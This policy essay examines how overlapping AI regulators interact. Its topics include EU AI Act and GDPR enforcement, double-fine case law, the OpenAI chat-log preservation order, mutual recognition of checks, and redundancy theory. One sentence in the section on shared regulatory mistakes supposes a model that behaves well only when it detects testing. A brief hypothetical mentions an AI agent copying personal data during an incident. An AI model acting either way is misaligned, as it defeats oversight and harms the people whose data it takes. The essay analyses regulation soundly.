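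A memorandum of understanding is a signed agreement between agencies about which of them handles which cases and what information they share. Agencies like memoranda because they don't require new legislation. But courts will not normally enforce a memorandum, and a new agency head can ignore it. Agencies also have weak incentives to honour one. If a data protection authority lends three engineers to a product regulator, its own backlog grows while the product regulator gets the credit for the case.

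A lead authority gives a company one regulator to deal with. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base leads any cross-border case. Other national authorities can object to its draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), to which they all belong, settles the dispute with a binding decision. This can be slow, and everyone depends on the lead authority's diligence. Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. After other authorities objected and the EDPB ruled, the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. In July 2026, the EDPB discussed whether authorities that receive complaints could lend resources to the lead authority, because AI is adding to the complaints that the authorities' staff already struggle to handle.

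Lawmakers can also require one agency to consult another before it acts. The duty is weak unless ignoring the answer has consequences. Under the US Endangered Species Act, an agency planning a dam that could harm a protected species must obtain a written opinion from the federal wildlife authorities. The agency may depart from the opinion, but it would then have to defend its choice in court without the wildlife authorities' support. Consultation takes time, and without a deadline a reluctant authority can delay a case by answering slowly.

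Joint rules take more effort. In 2010 the EPA, which limits greenhouse gases from cars, and the Department of Transportation, which sets fuel economy standards, issued a joint rule. A car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, so manufacturers could meet both sets of standards with a single national fleet. Freeman and Rossi treat this as a success, though Freeman had worked on the policy at the White House. Conditions were unusually good because both the president and the carmakers wanted a single policy. Joint guidance is easier to produce than a joint rule but doesn't bind courts.

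In a joint investigation, authorities can question the company once and pool their evidence. The usual obstacle is confidentiality, because each authority collects documents under a law that limits how they can be used. For example, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows the AI Office to use information from its new investigations "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Yet the amended Article 77 obliges market surveillance authorities to share documents with bodies that enforce fundamental rights, and the AI Office has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority. It is unclear how the two provisions apply together. The EDPB has asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators to exchange confidential information.

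Article 77 should at least reduce the duplicate information requests that the law firm Ashurst warned about in *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*, because an equality body can get documents from the market surveillance authority instead of the company. But the body can still ask the company directly if it has the power to do so.

### Giving the AI Office its own cases

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by giving a whole case to one authority. Since July 2026, Article 75 has made the Commission's AI Office the only enforcer of the AI Act for two groups of systems:

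- systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA)

Within the first group, national authorities still supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. For the rest of the group, the AI Office supervises the companies that make the systems, but it supervises users only if they belong to the same corporate group as the maker.

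| System | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| Hiring software that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
| Hiring software sold by the model's own developer | AI Office for the developer, national authority for employers |
| Medical software sold by the model's own developer | National authority |
| An assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office for the network's own group |

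Regulators still need to cooperate when one of them has exclusive competence. Suppose an employer uses an AI developer's hiring software and rejects too many older applicants. The national authority supervises the employer, but the developer holds the test results that could explain the problem, and only the AI Office can investigate the developer under the Act. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. The AI Office must also notify a national authority before banning a system from that country's market.

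Article 75 also does not affect other laws. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. If an AI agent copied personal data during such an incident, data protection authorities would also have questions about it.

### Banks and the European Central Bank

Just after lawmakers agreed on the AI Act, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported fears of a turf war. The European Central Bank (ECB) already checked AI when it supervised banks' models, and one policymaker thought the Commission's new role could conflict with that work.

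The final Act reduced this risk. National financial supervisors normally enforce the Act for banks' high-risk systems, and the AI Office's exclusive powers do not extend to those systems. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. National authorities must also report to the ECB any findings that could matter to its supervision.

EU capital rules require a bank that calculates its capital with its own rating model to use the same ratings in its lending decisions. The AI Act treats the lending use as high-risk but not the capital calculation. Suppose a national supervisor finds that the model gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts, a proxy for ethnicity, and orders the bank to drop that variable at once. If the change is material, the bank needs the ECB's permission before using the new version to calculate capital. Until it gets permission, it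 may have no lawful way to use one model for both purposes. The national supervisor and the ECB can prevent this by agreeing on a timetable before the order goes out.

### Joint guidance on the AI Act and the GDPR

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but they appear to have published no draft by early December 2026. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that, in November 2025, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions expected the guidelines in early 2026. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that a draft was still months away. In June, Roccia (2026) wrote in the privacy association IAPP's column *A view from Brussels* that it "could come soon".

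Roccia reports that the planned guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with examples. They could let an organisation combine its data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one document. The AI Office has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment and is accepting comments on it until 15 January 2027.

Earlier guidance suggests that such work takes a year or more. The Commission and the EDPB began their first joint guidelines in September 2024, according to *EU seeks public input* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The draft, which covers the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest platforms, came out in October 2025. For the DSA, the EDPB wrote guidance alone and took a year to get from a first version to the final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between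 the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

The DSA guidelines show how such documents can help companies design systems acceptable under two laws. The DSA requires platforms to protect children, which may mean checking users' ages, while the GDPR limits the data they can collect. The EDPB accepts the duty to protect children as a legal ground for necessary and proportionate checks. But it advises platforms to avoid methods that identify users unambiguously, and not to store their ages permanently on the basis of that duty alone. Courts could still disagree with the EDPB, and the guidance came too late for companies that had to design their systems before it appeared.

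### Britain's forum and Korea's rivals

Britain has no general AI law, so its regulators apply their existing powers to AI. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. The forum has staff and a yearly work plan but cannot decide cases or bind its members. In 2024 it opened a one-year pilot that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving more than one regulator. The advice was useful for planning but didn't bind the regulators that gave it.

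Two of its members faced conflicting aims when Google planned to stop supporting other companies' tracking cookies in its Chrome browser. The change promised more privacy, but it could also have strengthened Google's advertising business, which has plenty of data of its own. The competition regulator worked with the data protection regulator and in 2022 accepted binding commitments from Google about the replacement technology. Google later dropped the plan to remove the cookies. The regulators cooperated voluntarily, but they could hold Google to its commitments only because competition law made them enforceable.

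South Korea's agencies have competed more openly. The science ministry runs the AI Basic Act, while other agencies enforce the laws on competition, communications and personal data. A guide from the legal publisher Chambers advised foreign companies to watch the ministry, the competition regulator and the communications regulator. The communications regulator had its own bill on protecting AI users, and the ministry and the competition regulator were preparing separate rules for online platforms. In 2021 a Korea University professor had already complained to Asia Business Daily about "overlapping legislation" aimed at the same companies. He wanted the communications regulator to take charge of the online sector.

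The harm from this rivalry became clear in March 2025, when the competition regulator fined three mobile carriers about 114 billion won for coordinating the flow of customers between them. The carriers said they had followed the communications regulator's guidance on phone subsidies. A company that can be fined for following one regulator's advice has little reason to trust advice about AI unless every regulator with power over its AI system has agreed to it.

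### When one authority has to apply another's law

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice set rules for a regulator whose case depends on a law that another regulator enforces. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites without the users' consent. It considered the practice an abuse of market power, partly because it broke the GDPR. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

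The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR where it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But it must cooperate with the data protection authorities:

1. It must check whether they, or the Court, have already ruled on the same or similar conduct.
2. If they have, it cannot contradict their reading of the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
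3. If the ruling's scope is unclear, if they are still investigating, or if nobody has looked at conduct that it thinks breaks the GDPR, it must consult them and seek their cooperation.
4. They must answer within a reasonable time. If they do not answer or do not object, it may continue.

The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities, which raised no objection. The Court's rule is stronger than a memorandum because a company can challenge a decision that does not follow it, and an authority cannot block a case forever by failing to reply. Its weakness is that the Court did not define "reasonable time".

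The ruling concerned competition law, but it rests on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which binds all national authorities. A court would therefore probably apply it to AI. If a market surveillance authority suspected that a developer had trained a hiring program on unlawfully collected data, it would have to consult the data protection authority before relying on that breach. A data protection authority would likewise have to consult the market surveillance authority before relying on a breach of the AI Act.

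### When two fines are lawful

Cooperation does not settle whether both authorities may fine the company. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a second criminal proceeding against anyone who has already been finally acquitted or convicted of the same offence. This principle is called ne bis in idem, Latin for "not twice for the same thing". The EU's Court of Justice also applies it to administrative fines that are severe and meant to punish. The offence is the same if the person and the material facts are the same, even if the two laws call it different things.

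The Court explained the exceptions in two judgments on 22 March 2022. In *bpost* (C-117/20), Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million over a system of rebates, and a court had annulled the fine because the rebates were not discriminatory. The competition authority had also fined the company, about €37.4 million, for abusing its market power through the same rebates. The Court held that the law can allow a second case, even after an acquittal, on these conditions:

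- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims. Here one opened the postal market and the other protected competition.
- Clear rules let a company predict that both laws may apply and let the authorities coordinate.
- The authorities coordinate sufficiently and act close together in time.
- The penalties together are no heavier than the seriousness of the conduct justifies.

In *Nordzucker* (C-151/20), Austria's competition authority was already pursuing members of a sugar cartel in court when its German counterpart punished the cartel in 2014. Both cases involved a telephone call about the Austrian market. The exception did not apply because both authorities were enforcing the same ban on cartels with the same aim. Austria could act only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria.

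A second penalty can be hard to defend if regulators don't coordinate. Italy's consumer authority fined Volkswagen €5 million over software that cheated emissions tests, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion. In its 2023 judgment, the Court noted that the Italian authority had not taken part in an attempt to coordinate the proceedings.

### One hiring program under two laws

Suppose a retailer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion builds its own hiring program in 2028, and the program learns to mark down applicants who mention an illness. The retailer never did the bias testing that the AI Act requires, and it had no legal ground under the GDPR for using health data. The AI Act allows a fine of up to €60 million (3% of turnover) for the missing tests, and the GDPR allows up to €80 million (4%) for the unlawful use of health data.

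Both authorities can order the retailer to fix the program, because the order is a correction and not a punishment. The two fines are harder to justify. The retailer will argue that both punish the same facts, since it scored the same applicants on their health. The authorities might answer that failing to test the program is a separate omission. A fine for failing to keep logs would be easier to defend, because it concerns different conduct.

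If the facts are the same, the retailer may also argue that both laws protect applicants' fundamental rights, so its case resembles the sugar cartel case. But the laws' aims probably differ enough to distinguish the two cases. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety law with a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as directly protecting rights over personal data. The retailer could also foresee both proceedings, because Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider fines under other laws for the same conduct. The GDPR has no equally specific instruction, only a general power to weigh mitigating factors.

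The authorities should therefore agree on a plan at the start. The data protection authority could rule first on the health data, and the market surveillance authority could then rely on its findings. If the first fine were €20 million and the second authority thought the whole failure deserved €30 million, it could impose the remaining €10 million. Long gaps between the decisions would be risky. The AI Office normally has five years to impose a fine, and *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules would let six kinds of investigative step restart that period, up to a total of ten years. An AI Act fine imposed eight years after a GDPR fine might meet that deadline and still fail the Court's test.

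If the retailer bought the program instead, the market surveillance authority could fine the developer for poor testing and the data protection authority could fine the retailer for misusing health data. Neither would be punished twice, because they are different companies. But if French and Spanish market surveillance authorities both fined the developer, they would be enforcing the same law with the same aim. Article 99 makes an earlier fine for the same infringement a factor to take into account, whereas *Nordzucker* may rule out the second fine entirely unless each fine covers only the effects in its own country.

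A regulatory sandbox can bring the authorities together before anyone breaks a rule. If the retailer tests its program there and follows the authorities' plan and guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the AI Act. It also cannot be fined under the GDPR if the data protection authority took an active part and gave guidance on that law. The 2026 amendment requires national authorities to involve data protection authorities whenever a sandbox project uses personal data, and gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running. Participation is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that interpretations of the Act may differ between national sandboxes, and that developers may then choose the most convenient one.

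## When the conflicting rules come from different countries

No court can settle conflicts between EU and American law for both sides. Within the EU, if France and Spain both fine a developer for the same breach of the AI Act, the Court of Justice can decide whether the second fine stands. Preemption doesn't resolve transatlantic conflicts because it depends on a constitution that ranks federal law above state law. Lex specialis doesn't either, because it depends on both rules belonging to one legal system, where a judge can ask how lawmakers meant them to fit together. Neither the American rules on evidence nor the GDPR was written as an exception to the other. A judge in New York and a regulator in Dublin can therefore give a company opposite orders about the same file, and each can be right under the law they apply.

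Countries could settle conflicts between their rules by treaty but have seldom done so for AI. Courts can still weigh the foreign law, regulators can accept each other's checks, and companies can change what they sell or where they sell it.

### How American courts weigh foreign law

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987). People injured when a French light aircraft crashed in Iowa sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for design documents. A French "blocking statute" made it a crime to hand over such documents for a foreign lawsuit except through approved channels. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to use one of those channels, the Hague Evidence Convention, under which a court asks the foreign country's authorities to collect the evidence.

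All nine justices agreed that the convention was not the only lawful route, and by five votes to four the Court refused to make plaintiffs try it first. The companies had chosen to sell aircraft in the United States, so they should face the same burdens in court as their American competitors. An American judge could still order the documents despite the blocking statute, which mattered only as evidence of what France wanted to keep secret and why. The majority noted that the discovery order affected France and the French statute affected American court proceedings, and that neither could have the effect it would have in "a world of only one sovereign".

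Judges should apply comity, the respect that one country's courts give to another's laws, which is more than politeness but less than a strict duty. The Court listed five relevant factors without assigning them weights: how important the information is, how precise the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's interests would suffer more.

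Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought trial judges would do the balancing badly because most of them, unlike diplomats, don't know how to trade one country's interests against another's. He wanted courts to presume that plaintiffs should try the convention first. A dispute over ChatGPT's records suggests he had a point.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want ChatGPT's past answers as evidence that it reproduces their articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, still without a clear answer, she ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright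 Infringement Litigation* (2025) to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where privacy laws might require deletion.

The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who use the models through OpenAI's API. The court clarified two weeks later that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. In a letter of 14 May, the day after the order, OpenAI (2025) objected that it could no longer honour a user's attempt to delete a chat about a relative's health or immigration status. OpenAI mentioned its legal commitments around the world but did not name the GDPR.

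Wang refused to reconsider on 16 May, based on the relevance of the chats and the burden of keeping them. She reasoned, for example, that a user who had got round the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. She did not weigh any foreign country's interest. The district judge upheld the order in June and said it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

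The order clashed with the GDPR's right to erasure and its limit on storage. Campbell, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, calls OpenAI's position a "catch-22" that exposed it to European fines. The GDPR has an exception for data that a company needs to defend legal claims, including claims in courts outside Europe. This would have covered chats relevant to the lawsuit. But OpenAI could hardly argue in Europe that it needed every deleted chat, because it was arguing in New York that the deleted chats added nothing to the tens of billions it already had.

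For most deleted European chats, then, the two laws probably left OpenAI no lawful option, which makes this a contradiction in the strict sense. Leaving Europe would not have helped, since former users could still have asked OpenAI to erase old chats. OpenAI obeyed the American order, probably because an American judge could punish it at once while a European fine was distant and uncertain. When OpenAI addressed whether the order violated the GDPR in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it said that it "must follow the law". It kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. This reduced the risk to users but did not satisfy the GDPR, which treats storage as a use of data.

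If Wang had applied the Supreme Court's factors to the European chats, they would mostly have favoured an exemption:

| Factor | Deleted chats of European users |
|---|---|
| Importance to the case | Disputed, because OpenAI had kept tens of billions of other chats, though the deleted ones might differ |
| Precision of the request | Very low, because the order covered all output logs due for deletion |
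| Origin of the information | Users wrote the chats in Europe |
| Other ways to get it | Samples of the retained chats, or of deleted chats without names |
| National interests | American copyright owners' need for evidence, against a right that the EU's Charter protects |

The best argument for the order is that nobody can recover deleted evidence. An order to keep documents also intrudes less than an order to hand them over, which was the issue in the Supreme Court's case. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang stressed at a hearing that the order was "not forever". Even so, keeping a random sample of the European chats would have preserved most of their value as evidence and let OpenAI erase the rest.

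The parties ended the conflict by agreement in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. But OpenAI agreed to go on keeping chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the users were. Two of those domains end in Spain's ".es". Keeping those few accounts' chats is much easier to defend under the GDPR, because the publishers picked them out for the lawsuit.

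European users therefore waited more than four months for an exemption that came from negotiation between the parties, not from a judge's reasoning. The next dispute was over disclosure. By November 2025 the newspaper was demanding 20 million randomly chosen chats, and OpenAI wrote in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it was removing personal details from them first. The GDPR is stricter, because a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is not enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement.

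### What companies can do

Many companies apply the strictest rule everywhere. This works when everything the strict rule allows is also lawful under the looser one. For example, a company that reports every serious incident within 24 hours also meets any longer deadline. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this practice the Brussels effect, because the strictest rule in a large market is often the EU's. Switzerland plans only non-binding measures for private companies' AI, but the lawyer Gabriel Meier told Swissinfo that Swiss companies operating in the EU "will have to comply with the EU AI Act anyway".

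The strategy fails when each country is stricter on a different point. The company then has to find a design that satisfies both countries, and it may not like the result. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A developer could lawfully give German users a chatbot that follows China's rules by avoiding restricted subjects, but few Germans would want it.

Regional versions avoid this, as with the X-ray software that could show boxes in Europe and only alerts in the United States. They are practical when a company can vary what the rule covers by country, such as notices, storage periods and a chatbot's refusals. Training is much harder to vary, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many places, so one country's rule on training data tends to shape the product everywhere. Regional versions also do not work for a rule that applies worldwide.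 OpenAI could tell which chats came from Europe, but that did not help until the American order stopped covering them.

A company can also delay a product or keep it out of a market. In June 2024 Meta postponed its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to hold off training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". In March 2025 it launched the assistant in Europe as a text-only chatbot, with a model not trained on European users' data. Meta could therefore have lawfully released this version during the nine-month delay, but had judged that it was not worth releasing without local data.

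Companies' explanations for such delays deserve some suspicion. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open its systems to competitors. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that the features would harm competition. Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to the law and how much to Apple's wish to keep its systems closed.

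### Accepting another country's checks

Regulators can spare companies some of these choices through mutual recognition, where each country accepts product checks done in the other. The European Union and Switzerland have such an agreement for 20 product sectors. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), a product on the Swiss market can go on sale in the EU without extra administrative procedures, and vice versa.

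The agreement works only while the two sides' rules stay alike. When the MDR began to apply in 2021, they did not update the chapter on medical devices because the EU had tied the update to a wider political deal that collapsed that year, according to the trade association BIVDA. Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same obligations as those from any other non-EU country, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026). Their devices were no less safe than before. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) explains that a package signed on 2 March 2026 would restore recognition once it enters into force. AI rules change faster than device rules, so recognition of AI checks could lapse in the same way.

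Substituted compliance goes further, because a regulator accepts the foreign rule in place of its own. In 2013 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission found many rules in the EU, Japan and four other jurisdictions comparable to its own. A foreign bank that deals in swaps can meet the American requirement by following the comparable rule at home, but the commission can still punish a bank that breaks that rule. California's clause on federal incident reports works in much the same way. No country appears to have made such a finding about another's AI law.

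The AI Act provides for mutual recognition but not for substituted compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of notified bodies. A Canadian body would then test a product in Canada, but against the AI Act's requirements. No such agreement seems to cover the AI Act yet. The Swiss agreement does not list AI as a sector, so even after the EU resumes recognizing Swiss device certificates, a Swiss maker of an AI medical device would probably still need an EU body for the AI requirements.

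Private bodies have gone further than governments in accepting each other's work. Accreditation bodies, which check the organisations that issue certificates, have a worldwide arrangement for doing so. *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, reports that a single organisation took over the two older arrangements this year. The arrangement helps companies whose customers want a certificate, but it is not a treaty and does not oblige regulators to accept the certificate. The certifier BSI holds British, Dutch and American accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, which suggests that some customers still want local accreditation.

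### AI evaluations in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published agreement requires one country to accept another's evaluation of an AI model. The closest arrangement is cooperation on how to test. A network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

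The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) comes closest to recognition. The two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices and will explore coordinated evaluations, but neither has promised to skip a test because the other has done it.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has broader support. Nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The declaration has no clause on signatories recognising each other's results, and the United States, the EU, Google and Meta did not sign it.

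Before regulators could recognise each other's tests, the results would have to be comparable, because a regulator cannot rely on a foreign test without knowing what a pass means. AI evaluations also go out of date sooner than lift inspections, since a developer can update a model the following week. A recognition agreement would have to specify when an update requires a new test and who conducts it.

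American policy is the largest obstacle to an international agreement on AI security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Politico report that the EU's technology commissioner will keep seeking such an agreement despite US opposition. The EU also backs a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. In November, Uuk reported that Brussels hoped for a global deal after the US midterm elections. An agreement without the United States could still cover foreign testing of American models, but American authorities would not have to accept the results.

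## Why overlapping regulators might make AI safer or less safe

If Japan accepted a British test of an AI model, the developer would save the cost of a second test. The public would lose protection only if the second test would have caught a hazard the first missed. Preemption, exclusive competence and equivalence clauses involve the same trade-off because they can remove a check along with the duplicated work. Scholars of government have argued about second checks since the 1960s, mostly with examples from spaceflight, nuclear security and banking, and much of their disagreement is about a few probabilities.

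### The case for a second regulator

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued against the idea that a well-run government gives each task to exactly one agency. Engineers add spare parts to systems that must not fail, and the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that enough unreliable parts can form a reliable system. A 2022 post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, quotes Landau's conclusion that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring geometric gains in reliability.

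Suppose a regulator misses 20% of the hazardous AI products it examines. If a second, equally good regulator checks the same products and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it misses 20% of that 20%, so 4% get past both. A third such regulator would cut this to 0.8%. Three regulators cost three times as much as one, but let through only one twenty-fifth as many hazardous products.

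Landau also thought that an agency working alone could not easily discover its own mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him recommending that several competing strategies be tried separately and at the same time, since every plan is an experiment and needs something to compare it with. The blog gives the example of rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million each on average. It argues that nobody would have known this was too much if SpaceX had not offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, if one regulator made developers test hiring software on real applications and another accepted synthetic ones, officials could learn which method finds more bias, provided somebody compared the results.

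Presidents can use overlap to check what their officials tell them. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes how Franklin Roosevelt deliberately kept agencies' jurisdictions overlapping and used one source of information to challenge another.

The gain is larger when the regulators have different expertise. Suppose a medical regulator misses 20% of clinical hazards and 90% of privacy hazards, and a data protection authority does the reverse. If both kinds of hazard are equally common, either regulator alone misses 55% of them, while the pair misses 18%. Most of that improvement comes from each regulator catching hazards that the other hardly looks for, so it would persist despite many of the problems described below.

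### Mistakes that regulators share

According to Li (2019), the main value of having several regulators depends on them checking independently. Two regulators who read the same misleading test report will probably both approve the product. If half of all cases are like this, the second regulator adds nothing in that half, and 20% of hazards get through. In the other half, the second regulator works as Landau hoped, and 4% get through, which makes 12% overall.

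A third regulator would only reduce the misses from 12% to 10.4%, and no number of regulators could reduce them below 10%. Engineers know this limit well. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's archive, gives the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce a system's failure rate below the rate of failures with a common cause.

AI regulators are highly vulnerable to this problem because most of what they know about a system comes from its developer. The chest X-ray software has to satisfy two laws, but one notified body checks it against both, and no independent party repeats that work before sale. The result is therefore closer to the 20% for a single regulator than to the 4% for two independent ones. The data protection authority makes a separate judgment, but it seldom examines a product before sale.

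The same goes for frontier models. Officials in California, New York and Brussels will all read reports that one developer wrote from one set of tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, the officials are all likely to miss the problem.

### Free-riding and blame

People may take less care when they have a backup, whereas an aircraft's first engine does not become less reliable when a second is added. Gersen (2011) makes this point in *Designing Agencies* against treating agencies as parts of a machine. For example, a regulator working alone might miss 20% of hazards. If adding a second regulator led both to relax until each missed 45%, the pair would miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, assuming their misses were independent. The public would then be paying for two regulators to get the protection of one.

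Two independent regulators can together miss fewer hazards than one, even if each is less reliable on its own. If a single regulator misses a share p of hazards and each of the two misses a share q, the pair misses only q², so it does better when q is less than the square root of p. When p is 20%, q must be below about 45%. Shared mistakes lower this threshold. If the two regulators succeed or fail together in half of all cases, the pair misses half of q plus half of q², which reaches 20% when q is only about 31%.

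How far regulators would relax depends on their incentives. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each decide how carefully to watch for a hazard, and all suffer a penalty if everyone misses it. Let h be the probability that the hazard exists, q each member's chance of missing it, n the number of members and B the penalty. Each member takes more care until the burden of a little more equals h × qⁿ⁻¹ × B. Adding a second member lowers the qⁿ⁻¹ term from 1 to q, because each member's care now matters only when the other misses the hazard, so both relax.

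The team as a whole may still do better, depending on how quickly the cost of care rises.

- Suppose each halving of the miss rate costs the same amount. The equation then gives the same overall failure rate for any number of regulators. If one alone would miss 20%, two relax to 45% each, which is exactly the break-even point.
- Suppose each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Two regulators then miss 34% each and 12% together.
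- If each halving costs less than the one before, a second regulator makes things worse.

For AI, it seems most plausible that the remaining hazards get harder to find, because regulators presumably find the easy ones first. If so, a second regulator helps, but much less than Landau's arithmetic suggests.

Cheng kept the penalty fixed, but overlap may change it. If two agencies can blame each other for a disaster, each might suffer only half the penalty. If each halving of the miss rate takes the same effort, the two together would then miss 40% of hazards, twice as many as one fully responsible agency. This supports an old argument for clear responsibility, which *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces to the political scientist Herman Finer. In 1941 he called for clear lines of command so that ministers could answer for what their officials did. Gersen adds that when one agency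 is in charge, citizens know where to complain.

Competition could have the opposite effect. Suppose an agency suffered as much from missing a hazard that its rival caught as from missing one that led to disaster. It would then have the same incentive to be careful whatever its rival did, so neither agency would relax, and together they would miss 4% of hazards. For this to work, the public or the legislature must be able to see which agency found which hazards.

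The effect of overlap depends on the agencies' policy aims as well as their effort. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political principal, such as Congress, that decides how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies may have their own policy aims. Redundancy can help when those aims differ from the principal's. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. A principal who can take away an agency's jurisdiction may not need redundancy.

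On this model, if Congress wanted strict AI rules and trusted the Commerce Department to enforce them, it would do best to leave the department in sole charge. If it doubted the department's commitment, it would want state attorneys general as a second enforcer. But Congress writes a statute once, while the department's leaders change every few years, so overlap is partly a safeguard against a future secretary who is less committed to enforcing the rules.

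Critics can take the free-riding argument too far. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make a nuclear plant less secure through shared errors, shirking and overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because one feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found support for two of these three effects. But Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. The same reply works for regulators, since under the numbers above, each would have to relax enough to more than double its misses before a second, independent regulator became useless.

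### Stopping safe products

Regulators can also err by stopping a product that is safe. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA can launch a shuttle that will fail or ground one that would have flown safely. Whether an extra checker reduces the first error or the second depends on who can block a launch.

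Suppose each regulator misses 20% of dangerous products and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous products that get through | Safe products that regulators block |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two may block | 4% | 19% |
| Both of two must agree to block | 36% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 2.8% |

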